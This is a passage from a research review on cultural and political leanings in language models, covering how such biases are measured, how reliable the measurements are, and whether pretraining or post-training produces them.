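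Mor-Lan and colleagues built a larger test of this type, called LocQA. It has 44 questions in 12 languages and 2,156 answers for 49 countries and regions. The questions cover topics such as the legal drinking age, the first president and the end of the tax year. Translators avoided wording that would point to a particular country. For example, the Hebrew version uses a loanword for "parliament" because the usual Hebrew word would refer to Israel's.

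For each language other than English, the researchers calculated

American lean = share of responses that include the American answer − share expected from coincidence

The drinking age, for example, is 21 in both the United States and Indonesia, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian may be giving either country's answer. The lean averaged 0.24 across all 32 models, the difference between the 50% and 26% reported earlier. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, a model from the United Arab Emirates, to 0.42 for Grok 4.

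Some of the answers that count toward a high score are at least partly correct. The most common problem, in 17.5% of responses, was that the model gave a correct local answer and needlessly added the American one. When asked in Korean for "my" international dialling code, for example, one model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7%, the model preferred an answer that is valid in the United States and in some of the countries where people speak the language of the question. For a Spanish speaker, 911 is the right emergency number in Mexico but not in Spain.

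The American answer replaced the local one entirely in only 6.5% of responses. One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, answered 1787, the year the American constitution was signed. This mistake is much worse for a user than an unnecessary mention of the United States, but both raise the score.

The lean also varied by subject. It was strongest for questions about language and about government and infrastructure, at roughly 0.23 to 0.30, and only 0.07 for leisure and culture, which includes sport and retirement. On leisure and culture, the models more often gave an answer from a country where people speak the language, but those answers skewed heavily towards the most populous of these countries.

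### How well "Western" describes the pattern

The studies broadly agree that most models favour personal freedom and tolerance more than most of the world's people do, whether researchers use map positions, the full spread of survey answers or moral dilemmas. On the map, the models are furthest from countries in Africa and the Middle East. These findings are not fully independent, because many of the studies draw on the same survey and some test the same models.

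"Western" is too broad a description of language models, and "American" is only partly accurate. Models often default to American facts, but the countries closest to OpenAI's models on the map were Sweden, Australia, the Netherlands and Finland. The United States is more religious and has stronger national pride than most of these, so a model that gave typical American answers would be lower on the map. A model could therefore quote American law to a user in Spain but give answers about religion that are closer to Finland's than to those of the United States.

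Language models can also lean towards the values of countries outside the West. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages. The models' answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, even when the prompt named another culture.

Some Western countries are also underrepresented. In English, the models in LocQA gave answers valid for Australia and New Zealand less often than they would have if answers were spread evenly across countries. In Spanish, they favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Bolivia, Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador. The models tended to give answers for countries with larger populations more often, but the increase shrank as population grew. A country with ten times as many speakers scored only about 0.19 higher on a scale where 1 means an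 even share. Population explained about 41% of the variation between countries, so other factors must explain the rest, possibly including how much each country publishes online.

The Economist also gave the models questions from a survey of American voters and concluded that, in American terms, "ai models are Democrats." All except DeepSeek V3.2 supported affirmative action for women and minorities. Grok was closer to the centre on economic questions but as liberal as the others on social ones. A typical model's social views would therefore be as unfamiliar to many Americans as to a conservative Pole or Brazilian.

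*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted World Values Survey respondents into five groups by their scores on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction, without regard to nationality. One group, about 24% of respondents, gave all ten values low scores. Another, about 10%, put great weight on stimulation, power and self-direction. Countries were mixtures of the five groups and differed mainly in the proportions.

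## How reliable are the measurements?

Researchers who compare a model with survey respondents assume that asking the questions slightly differently would give much the same result. If the result does change, the model's score may be noise produced by arbitrary details, such as the order of the options. The score may also depend on context, so that a model leans one way when it advises a user and another way when it judges a stranger. Or the score may vary but always stay on the same side of most people's scores, which would indicate a stable lean.

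Few researchers have checked whether these measurements are reliable. *GYROval* reviews 14 earlier tests of models' values and finds that only three reported any statistics on whether their results would replicate.

### Forced answers and reworded questions

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues examined the Political Compass, the 62-statement questionnaire that Feng and colleagues gave to their partisan models. Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the questionnaire to language models, 10 used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four answers.

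When Röttger and colleagues did not press models to choose an answer, all ten models often failed to choose. Four never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Adding pressure, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die, made some models choose but hardly affected GPT-4. A score from forced answers describes what a model picks when the prompt rules out a balanced reply, and few users write such prompts.

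Small differences in wording also changed the results. The researchers wrote ten versions of the opening question with the same meaning. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, moved it across the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another.

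Röttger and colleagues also asked for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear position. In free text, GPT-3.5 reversed its usual multiple-choice answer on 19 statements and a Mistral model did so on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. Random noise would have produced changes in both directions, so the format must have shifted the answers in one direction.

Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the compass under all ten multiple-choice wordings, so the test could identify their quadrant but not how far into it they were.

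### Option order and the missing neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, ran similar checks on cultural surveys. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These trivial changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries compared, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the options could therefore affect which country a model appears to resemble.

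They found similar instability in a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote applicants' cover letters into pairs expressing opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated the letters. Asking the models for reasons before they rated the letters greatly changed their preferences between long-term and short-term thinking (effect size 0.77), but hardly changed their preferences about hierarchy (0.02).

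Khan and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers about a few values predict its answers about others. They had models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on all six of the survey's dimensions. Groups based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance, so a model that gives American answers about individualism may not do so about hierarchy. Human survey data showed the same pattern, so this is a weakness of short questionnaires more than of models.

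Leaving out a neutral option can make a model express a preference it otherwise wouldn't. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between two outcomes and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues made similar comparisons with a "no preference" option, and GPT-4o chose it every time. When they removed the option, unequal preferences appeared. These preferences may reflect a real but weak association that determines the answer only when the model has to choose. They are poor evidence that the model would favour one nationality when it could stay neutral.

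*GYROval* cites a result from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that casts even more doubt on these measurements. After they corrected for models' preferences for certain answer positions and labels, such as "A", the models' survey answers tended towards random choice.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

Personality questionnaires often mix statements such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. A respondent who agrees with both shows a response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the question.

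Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used such pairs to separate the two. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5, F is a respondent's average answer to statements like the first, and R is the average answer to their opposites. Then

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

Someone who answers 5 to a statement about being anxious and 1 to its opposite has a trait score of 5 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire had not included the opposite statement, the model would have scored 4 and looked anxious.

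Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, but 9–16% of the variation between people. Across 29 tests of personality and risk-taking, models' answers looked most consistent on the tests with the fewest reverse-worded questions. A high score on a standard measure of reliability may therefore only show that a model strongly tends to choose one end of the scale.

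These tests did not cover cultural values. The percentages also describe differences between models, so they cast more doubt on rankings of models than on a lean that nearly all models share. The Inglehart–Welzel map is also partly protected because a few of its questions are scored in opposite directions. A model that always chose high numbers would rate God as very important, which is a traditional answer, and abortion as always justifiable, which is a secular one, so the two answers would partly cancel out.

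Another possibility is that models recognise what a questionnaire is testing. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) rewrote 84 questions from a personality test and a values test to make their subjects less obvious. Answers to questions about the same personality trait then became less consistent with each other in all eight models. Answers about the same value became less consistent in only five, which could be chance.

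### When the shape of a country's answers decides the score

A model asked the same question a hundred times may give nearly the same answer each time, while people within every country give different answers. This lack of variation worsens the model's score on measures that compare the whole spread of answers, such as the Wasserstein distance, and the effect is larger for some countries than others.

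Suppose a question has answers from 1 to 10, and we divide the Wasserstein distance by 9 so that it runs from 0 to 1. In one country, everyone answers 5. In a second, half the people answer 1 and half answer 9, so the average is also 5. A model that always answers 7 is two steps from everyone in the first country, a distance of 0.22. In the second country, it is six steps from half the people and two steps from the rest, which averages to four steps, or 0.44. Any other single answer from 1 to 9 would also give 0.44 there. The model looks closer to the first country only because people there agree with each other.

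Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) encountered this problem with real data in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. They assigned three open models 63 personas, each combining a country, sex, age group and level of education, and asked how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times per persona. The table gives the average distance between the models' answers and those of real respondents who match the persona.

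| Respondents | Bielik-11B, made in Poland | Gemma3-12B, made in the United States | Qwen3-4B, made in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovak | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| American | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

No model's answers were closest to those of people in its maker's country. Slovakia stands in for Poland, which was missing from the survey wave. Qwen's answers were furthest from those of Chinese respondents, because it mostly answered 7 or 8 even when given a Chinese persona, whereas 52% of them answered 1.

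Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the other two models' closeness to China to how the Chinese answers are distributed, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. The Chinese average is 2.8, so a model that answered 1 every time would be (2.8 − 1)/9, or 0.20, from the Chinese respondents as a whole, almost as close as Bielik came. The US average is 6.7 and 39% of people there answered 10, so no single repeated answer could come that close.

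The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona, which conflicts with its reported distance of 0.199 from China. A constant 7 would be at least 0.47 away, so Gemma must have given much lower answers for many of the Chinese personas.

The distribution of a country's answers cannot explain differences between models on the same country, such as the gap between Bielik and Qwen on China. But the study used only one question and three fairly small models, so it does not rule out that models favour their makers' countries on other values.

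Scores can also mislead when a model gives similar answers for every country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* found that models' outputs for different countries were close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Such a model will score well on countries near the middle, even if it cannot tell one country from another. The researchers therefore also considered how far a model's answers moved from the global average.

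### Averaging, balancing and free text

Researchers can remove some of these faults. *Measuring the Machine* asked each World Values Survey question in 6 to 20 ways and combined the results, which made them more stable. Some models had answered differently depending on whether "God" was capitalized, and they preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important". Averaging over wordings cancels out effects that push answers in different directions, but not any bias that all the wordings share.

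Researchers can correct for the effect of option order by showing the options in every order and averaging the answers. *GYROval* describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 92% of the time. Averaging over all 32 arrangements of the prompt corrected this bias.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which tested 30 variants of its prompts, found that the question about whether abortion is justifiable was among the least reliable. Some models also refused to answer some questions, and according to the paper, refusals are most likely on contested topics. Attitudes to abortion and homosexuality help define the value map, so safety training that discourages opinions could make a model harder to place on it.

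Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, compared survey-like ratings with other kinds of answer. They presented 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open models. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in both orders, and wrote their own. In all 18 configurations with enough data, the order of the options affected the choice, by up to 16 percentage points.

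In all 17 configurations that Chetvergov and colleagues could test, models tended to choose the response they had rated higher, and 10 of these results passed every statistical check. The researchers then used the ratings, choices and free-text answers separately to rank ten values, such as security and tradition, by how strongly the answers expressed them. The rankings from ratings and choices had a median correlation of 0.73, but those from ratings and free text had a correlation of only 0.43.

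*GYROval* reports an even weaker link in the same data, with a median correlation of 0.04 between the ranking from a standard values questionnaire and the ranking from the same model's free text. If that is right, the questionnaire was almost useless for predicting the values the models would express in their own words. However, software had to infer the values from the free text, and the five scoring methods that Chetvergov and colleagues compared often disagreed, so some of the mismatch may come from the scoring.

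### How well model rankings hold up

In each *GYROval* scenario, a model chooses between two reasonable options. The 224 distinct scenarios cover every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight aspects of the value map's two axes. A model's score on one axis is the share of its choices that favour secular values, and its score on the other is the share that favour personal freedom. *GYROval* tested 20 models, 11 of them also in Russian and at a second temperature.

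The scores depended heavily on the model's role. On average, models chose the secular or freedom-favouring option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, 67% when advising a user and 57% when acting as the user's agent. The theme mattered almost as much. Models chose that option 76% of the time in family scenarios and 55% in scientific ones. Switching to Russian moved scores by only three or four points on average, and changing the temperature had no significant effect.

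Kendall's W measures how well the models kept their order across roles. It is 1 if the order is the same in every role and averages 0.25 for four random orders. It was 0.74 for personal freedom and 0.51 for secular values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places.

This stability may be partly artificial. The scenarios always listed the options in the same order, and the secular or freedom-favouring option was second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify it. A model that tended to choose the second option would score high in every role, theme and language, so its rank would be stable whatever its values. The researchers say a pilot study found no substantial order effect, but they did not record its size or which models it used. They also used a single prompt template and tested no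 people, so the results compare models only with each other.

### Are larger and newer models more consistent?

Meyer and colleagues found that commercial models had about half the average response bias of open ones (0.23 against 0.48), but still well above that of the average person (0.09). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus still gave noticeably different profiles depending on which half of the questions the researchers used. Among open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, size made little difference.

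*GYROval* found that a company's larger model sometimes gave more consistent scores across roles than its smaller one. On the personal-freedom axis, scores varied between roles by 11 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 25 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 12 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But GPT-5's scores varied by 31 points, and scores for the Russian model GigaChat-2-Max varied by 46, more than for the smaller GigaChat-2-Pro.

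*Do LLMs Have Values?*, which put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, concludes that answers have become more concentrated with each generation, but some of its figures don't fit this trend. The spread was larger for GPT-5 (0.150) than for the older GPT-4.1 (0.080), and Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest spread of the 22 models listed (0.480). Models released since these tests may behave differently.

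A measurement can also be consistent without being valid. Five of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested answered all 300 personality questions with the same number, so their answers were perfectly consistent but revealed nothing about personality.

### Noise, context or a stable lean

The results most likely to be noise are precise ones, such as which country is closest to a model or which of two similar models is more secular, and preferences that appear only when a researcher removes the neutral option. Khan and colleagues could change answers by more than the typical difference between countries just by rearranging the options, and Meyer and colleagues show that response habits can look like differences in character.

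Many of the larger shifts follow patterns that context explains. The models in *GYROval* were more permissive when judging others than when acting for a user. Those that Röttger and colleagues tested disagreed more in essays than in multiple-choice answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* found that prompts describing pressure from social norms shifted eight of ten values, while concern for other people's welfare hardly changed. A single score cannot represent a model whose answers vary this way, though a separate score for each use might.

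There is also evidence that the lean is stable, mainly in its general direction. GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in one quarter of the Political Compass, though they moved widely within it, and the lean towards self-expression appears in studies that use different questions and models. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, the answers of about half of 21 representative models varied less than those of any national population. Most models were also further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other, so on that measure the models share a lean that no country's population has.

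## Does the skew come from pretraining or from later training?

If a finished assistant shows a skew that its base model lacks, post-training must have created the skew or brought it out. Several developers publish both the base model and the finished assistant, and most comparisons of the two suggest that the skew comes from post-training. But the pretraining corpus must matter too, since adding Chinese state media to it changed a model's answers even when every copy then had the same post-training.

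### Taking sides between countries

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested whether post-training makes models favour their maker's side in international disputes. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Each of their 79 scenarios describes a clash between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace, killing the crew. One side blames a navigation error, and the other says the incursion was deliberate. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably.

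The researchers filled in the scenarios with every pairing of eight countries, in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first option. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name the other country in answer to this question, so the main analysis used only the 31 scenarios in which answers usually reversed in this way.

The results are in log-odds:

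log-odds = log P(China) − log P(other country)

P is the probability that the model gives to each answer, and the logarithms are natural. A score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is not significantly different from 0. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. The change of 3.06 multiplied the odds by about 21. The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but that figure is the chat model's odds, not the change from the base model.

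| Chinese model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The Western models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) all moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models, all except Yi, therefore moved in the direction Bladon and Bent associate with the maker's country or region, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

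The description "favouring the maker's country" also fits the Western models only loosely. They leaned against China least when the other country was the United States, where two of the three companies are based. The chat model from Mistral, a French company, leaned against France when the scenarios were in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when they were in French (+0.45).

Qwen's lean persisted across several checks. It was as strong in disputes over trade and borders as in more sensitive ones over sovereignty and nuclear programmes. When the researchers replaced real countries with invented ones, Qwen most favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and least favoured "Bretherland", which sounds English. Mistral most favoured Bretherland. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its score for which country was more justified from +3.09 to +1.37.

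Qwen leaned toward China much less when it explained its reasoning before choosing. Its log-odds fell to +0.84, and it picked China about as often as the other country because it tended to choose option B, whichever country that was. A user who asks Qwen to discuss a dispute may therefore see far less bias than the forced choice suggests.

### An unexpected preference for Japan

A model may also favor some countries when it chooses examples. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote 1,320 open-ended questions about culture, such as what values shape family life, and told models to choose a place and answer briefly. They put the questions to eight widely used models in 24 languages. Another model then identified the countries in each answer, with 98% accuracy in a manual check of 264 answers.

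Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of answers named a country where the language of the question is official. Outside those countries, five models named Japan most often, two named the United States, and Google's Gemini named the two countries equally often. Of the two Chinese models, Qwen named Japan more than four times as often as China, and DeepSeek more than three times as often.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave the English questions to the base and post-trained versions of eight other models to find out when this pattern appears. The table shows the averages. The first five rows are counts out of 1,320 questions. The evenness score would be 1 if a model named every country equally often.

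| Measure | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Answers naming the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Answers naming Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Answers naming India | 146 | 92 |
| Answers naming China | 70 | 97 |
| Questions without a usable answer | 243 | 13 |
| Different countries named | 116 | 149 |
| Evenness | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The post-trained models often named more countries than the base models but spread their answers less evenly. For example, the smaller Llama model named 174 countries after post-training, up from 109, while its evenness score fell from 0.78 to 0.66. It added many countries that it rarely mentioned, and a few countries made up a larger share of its answers.

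The base models already named the United States more than any other country. They also left many more questions unanswered, which affects the comparison with the post-trained models. As a share of answered questions, mentions of the United States fell from 28% to 26% after post-training, while mentions of Japan rose from 14% to 26%. On average, post-training added a preference for Japan to an existing American one, but individual models differed widely. Mentions of the United States rose from 146 to 580 in Mistral and fell from 606 to 386 in the largest Qwen model.

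These results partly support Bladon and Bent's, and they come from a different kind of test, since the questions involve no dispute. Post-training increased mentions of China in all three Qwen models, in one case from 32 to 310, and reduced them in every Llama, Gemma and Mistral model. But Mistral also named France less often after post-training, so the maker's country doesn't explain Mistral's choices.

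The OLMo models show more precisely when the change happens, because their developers also publish the versions that have had only supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the number of answers naming each country for the base model, the supervised fine-tuned version, and the final model.

| Model | United States | Japan | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 97 → 520 → 566 | 64 → 130 → 163 | 0.84 → 0.63 → 0.64 |
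| OLMo 2 32B | 216 → 390 → 368 | 61 → 361 → 221 | 0.77 → 0.65 → 0.71 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 186 → 212 → 171 | 35 → 395 → 478 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.64 |

In all three models, most of the concentration appeared at supervised fine-tuning, and later training did not undo it. The top country was the United States for the smaller OLMo 2 model and Japan for Olmo 3. This suggests that the choice of fine-tuning examples matters, although the two generations also differed in pretraining.

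### Example answers set a model's stance early

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues looked at supervised fine-tuning more closely by saving copies of models during training. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, and Alpaca contains model-generated tasks and answers. They asked each saved copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers were supportive, neutral or opposed.

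WildChat and Alpaca were meant to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also changed the smaller Llama model's answers on immigration. WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and that probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 15 points. The datasets differ in the same way. Of the examples on the topics tested, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

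Preference optimisation with two popular datasets usually changed these stances much less, though two of the three methods raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in these datasets mostly differ in style, so the datasets contain little information about which stance to prefer.

To test this explanation, the researchers generated a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts and marked the supportive one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. PPO, a method that penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, had almost no effect. The effect of preference data therefore depends on both the content of the answers and the training method.

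These experiments also make it harder to draw the distinction between people and data in Bladon and Bent's title. AI models wrote much of the text in WildChat and all of the answers in Alpaca. A developer who fine-tunes on such answers may pass on another model's skew, which could come partly from that model's pretraining corpus.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study of Olmo 3 7B, found a larger role for direct preference optimisation (DPO). It used 43,960 queries that each implicitly required the model to choose between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. The model's ranking of these values changed most during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It changed little during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that software could check. Safety-related values rose in the ranking during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during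 DPO.

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels partly predicted the changes during DPO from the preference data before training. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. If this method worked for cultural values, developers could check a dataset for an unwanted lean before using it. But so far these studies concern an assistant's manner and views on public issues, not differences between national cultures.

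### How little post-training data concerns culture

Post-training could also create a skew by leaving most cultures out. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by cultural content, subject, place and language. They counted a sample as cultural if it involved things like local customs, food, holidays or social preferences.

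| Dataset | Use | Cultural samples |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference optimisation | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |

The share of cultural samples is far lower in all the post-training datasets than in CulturaX, though it does not fall steadily from stage to stage. It is lower partly because developers want models to be good at technical work. Mathematics makes up about 42% of Dolci samples and less than 0.1% of CulturaX samples. But the gap also exists within subjects. In the humanities and arts, 88% of CulturaX samples are cultural, compared with 49% in Dolci.

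The size of the drop is uncertain because the samples are not directly comparable. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole web pages from CulturaX but only the users' side of post-training examples, and a short request has less room to mention a custom than a long page does. They also took up to 10,000 pages in each language other than English, so languages with little text count for much more than in the full corpus. Human annotators often disagreed about which samples were cultural, and in English the model's labels agreed only weakly with the annotators' majority label.

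The labels also make the preference for Japan harder to explain. In the English part of CulturaX, the United States accounts for 18% of the cultural samples that concern an identifiable place, the largest share, followed by India, Britain, Australia and Canada. The post-trained models that named Japan in a quarter of their English answers were trained on other corpora, but if those corpora are similar, the models were not simply copying how often English web pages discuss each country.

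Sahu and colleagues then tested whether labels could help a model use the cultural material that remains. They fine-tuned two copies of a small Cohere base model on the same 3.1 million multilingual examples. For one copy, they added labels to the prompts and answers, but removed some labels at random so that the model would not depend on them.

| Test | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels |
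|---|---|---|
| NormAd (social norms) | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| BLEnD (everyday cultural facts) | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 41.3% | 47.3% |

The labels helped with norms and stereotypes without adding any examples, but they did not improve factual knowledge. The labels also described each example's subject, task, place and language, so the cultural ones may not account for all of the improvement. In a separate test, the researchers trained an already fine-tuned model further on only the cultural examples. This barely changed its score on norms and lowered its mathematics score by five points.

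The study shows that post-training datasets contain little about culture. Neither test varied the share of cultural data in post-training while keeping everything else the same, so the study does not establish that this shortage makes models favour one culture over another.

### Answers that post-training removes

Post-training can also affect a model's apparent values by teaching it not to answer. *The Alignment Veto* tested this with 864 survey questions, 26 models and 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions covered subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

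The larger Olmo 3 model refused 9% of these sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 19% after preference optimisation and 36% after reinforcement learning. The answers it did give became no less accurate, scoring 0.60, 0.67 and 0.67 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with a country's average survey answer. Accuracy should have fallen if post-training had erased the model's information about these countries. Altering models' internal processing in experiments could also turn refusals on and off, which suggests that post-training blocks some answers the models could have given.

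Refusals explain only part of the mismatch between the models and the surveys. Models often refused 11 of the 29 questions but were fairly accurate when they answered. They readily answered another nine, mostly about gender equality, and got them wrong. The remaining nine produced few refusals or errors. The wrong answers could come from the pretraining corpus or from post-training examples, and changing how often a model refuses would not correct them.

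The blocking also seems limited to a narrow range of subjects. In a broader set of 222 questions, the answers that models withheld were, on average, no closer to the survey results than the answers they gave.

### Problems with comparing base models

Unlike a chat model, a base model has not learned to answer questions. In Bladon and Bent's test, Mistral's base model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score depends on a tiny part of what it might have written. Even Mistral's chat model gave them only 9% in English.

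The other six base models gave the two letters at least 99%, but that does not prove that their answers depended on the scenario. A model that always picked A would score 0 once the researchers averaged the two orders, just as a neutral model would. Bladon and Bent accept that they cannot tell whether post-training creates a preference or makes the test sensitive to one that already existed. They argue that the test clearly works on Qwen because it detected a strong lean in the chat version, but this shows only that it works on the chat version.

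Some models released as base models may have been trained on instructions and answers too. GLM 4's base model already had strong preferences between countries, and GLM 4 was the only family in which post-training reduced them. Bladon and Bent suspect that the base model's training included instruction data, so they exclude it when they describe base models as nearly neutral. They still count GLM 4 among the six models that moved towards their maker's side.

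Seven models are too few to establish a general rule. If each were equally likely to shift in either direction, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight. Without GLM the split would be five to one, and one at least that lopsided would occur more than one time in five. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence, with a probability of about 3%, but Qwen's very large shift contributes much of the average. All seven are also fairly small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

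Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared the stages in more base models, but only in English. The preference for Japan may appear at a different stage in Arabic or Hindi. Their base models also needed a different prompt, which began with worked examples, including two about religion in countries the researchers had chosen. If a model repeated one of these countries, they treated the question as unanswered. They also gave this prompt to three finished OLMo models, which still tended to favour the United States and Japan, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

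### Does post-training select from what pretraining supplies?

Pretraining may give a model a wide range of cultural associations, and post-training may determine which of them it normally expresses. This would explain the evidence for both stages. A base model can continue a letter about ageing parents in the voice of a dutiful daughter or an American advice columnist. Fine-tuning on thousands of answers in the columnist's style would make the model use that voice by default, but it could still write as the daughter. Kan and colleagues similarly attribute the differences between Western and Chinese models to pretraining followed by human feedback.

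If this is right, the associations should exist before post-training begins. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for them using a theory that divides moral concerns into five kinds, such as care, loyalty and respect for authority. Base models already represented all five separately, and post-training strengthened or weakened these representations differently across model families. Veselovsky and colleagues found that post-trained models keep local knowledge that appears only when the prompt gives the cultural context, which also fits this explanation.

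A model should also have a narrower range of material to draw on in languages that make up little of its training data. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 between a language's share of Common Crawl and the number of countries that models named in that language. Models named an average of 157 countries in English and 38 in Amharic. This is only a correlation, and models may also name fewer countries in Amharic because they are less fluent in it.

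Values from earlier training should also be able to survive post-training, unless the later examples work against them. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) instilled compassion for animals in models during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Later helpfulness training weakened this compassion, while coding training preserved it. The result held for two datasets and two training methods. This suggests that the technical data in Sahu and colleagues' samples may displace values from pretraining less than general-purpose chat data does, though compassion for animals may not behave like a cultural norm.

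The clearest experiment on how post-training selects between competing views uses American opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained three base models on 11 mixtures of answers, from none matching the first group to all of them, in steps of 10 percentage points. They measured each model's lean as

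agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. If 70% of the training examples gave the Democratic answer and the model simply copied that balance, its agreement with Democrats would be 0.7.

With all five combinations of training methods, the models exaggerated the majority in their post-training data on questions whose content had appeared in training. They moved in the same direction on new questions, but less strongly. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues compared the full spread of probabilities, so it was not just a result of always taking the most likely answer. Post-training can therefore turn a modest majority into a strong default, though asking the models to reason before answering brought them close to the balance in the data.

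Another round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture removed an existing preference, whereas DPO on the same mixture left it almost unchanged. Preferences also passed from one model to another through training examples that contained no explicit opinion questions. A preference for Japan could spread this way between models trained on each other's output, although the experiment did not test this.

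We would expect exaggeration if post-training selects among existing associations, but exaggeration does not rule out that post-training installs new ones. All three base models had probably been trained on a great deal of text about American politics, and the researchers did not vary that text. The state-media experiment did vary the earlier training text, but it concerned attitudes to a government, not family or religious norms.

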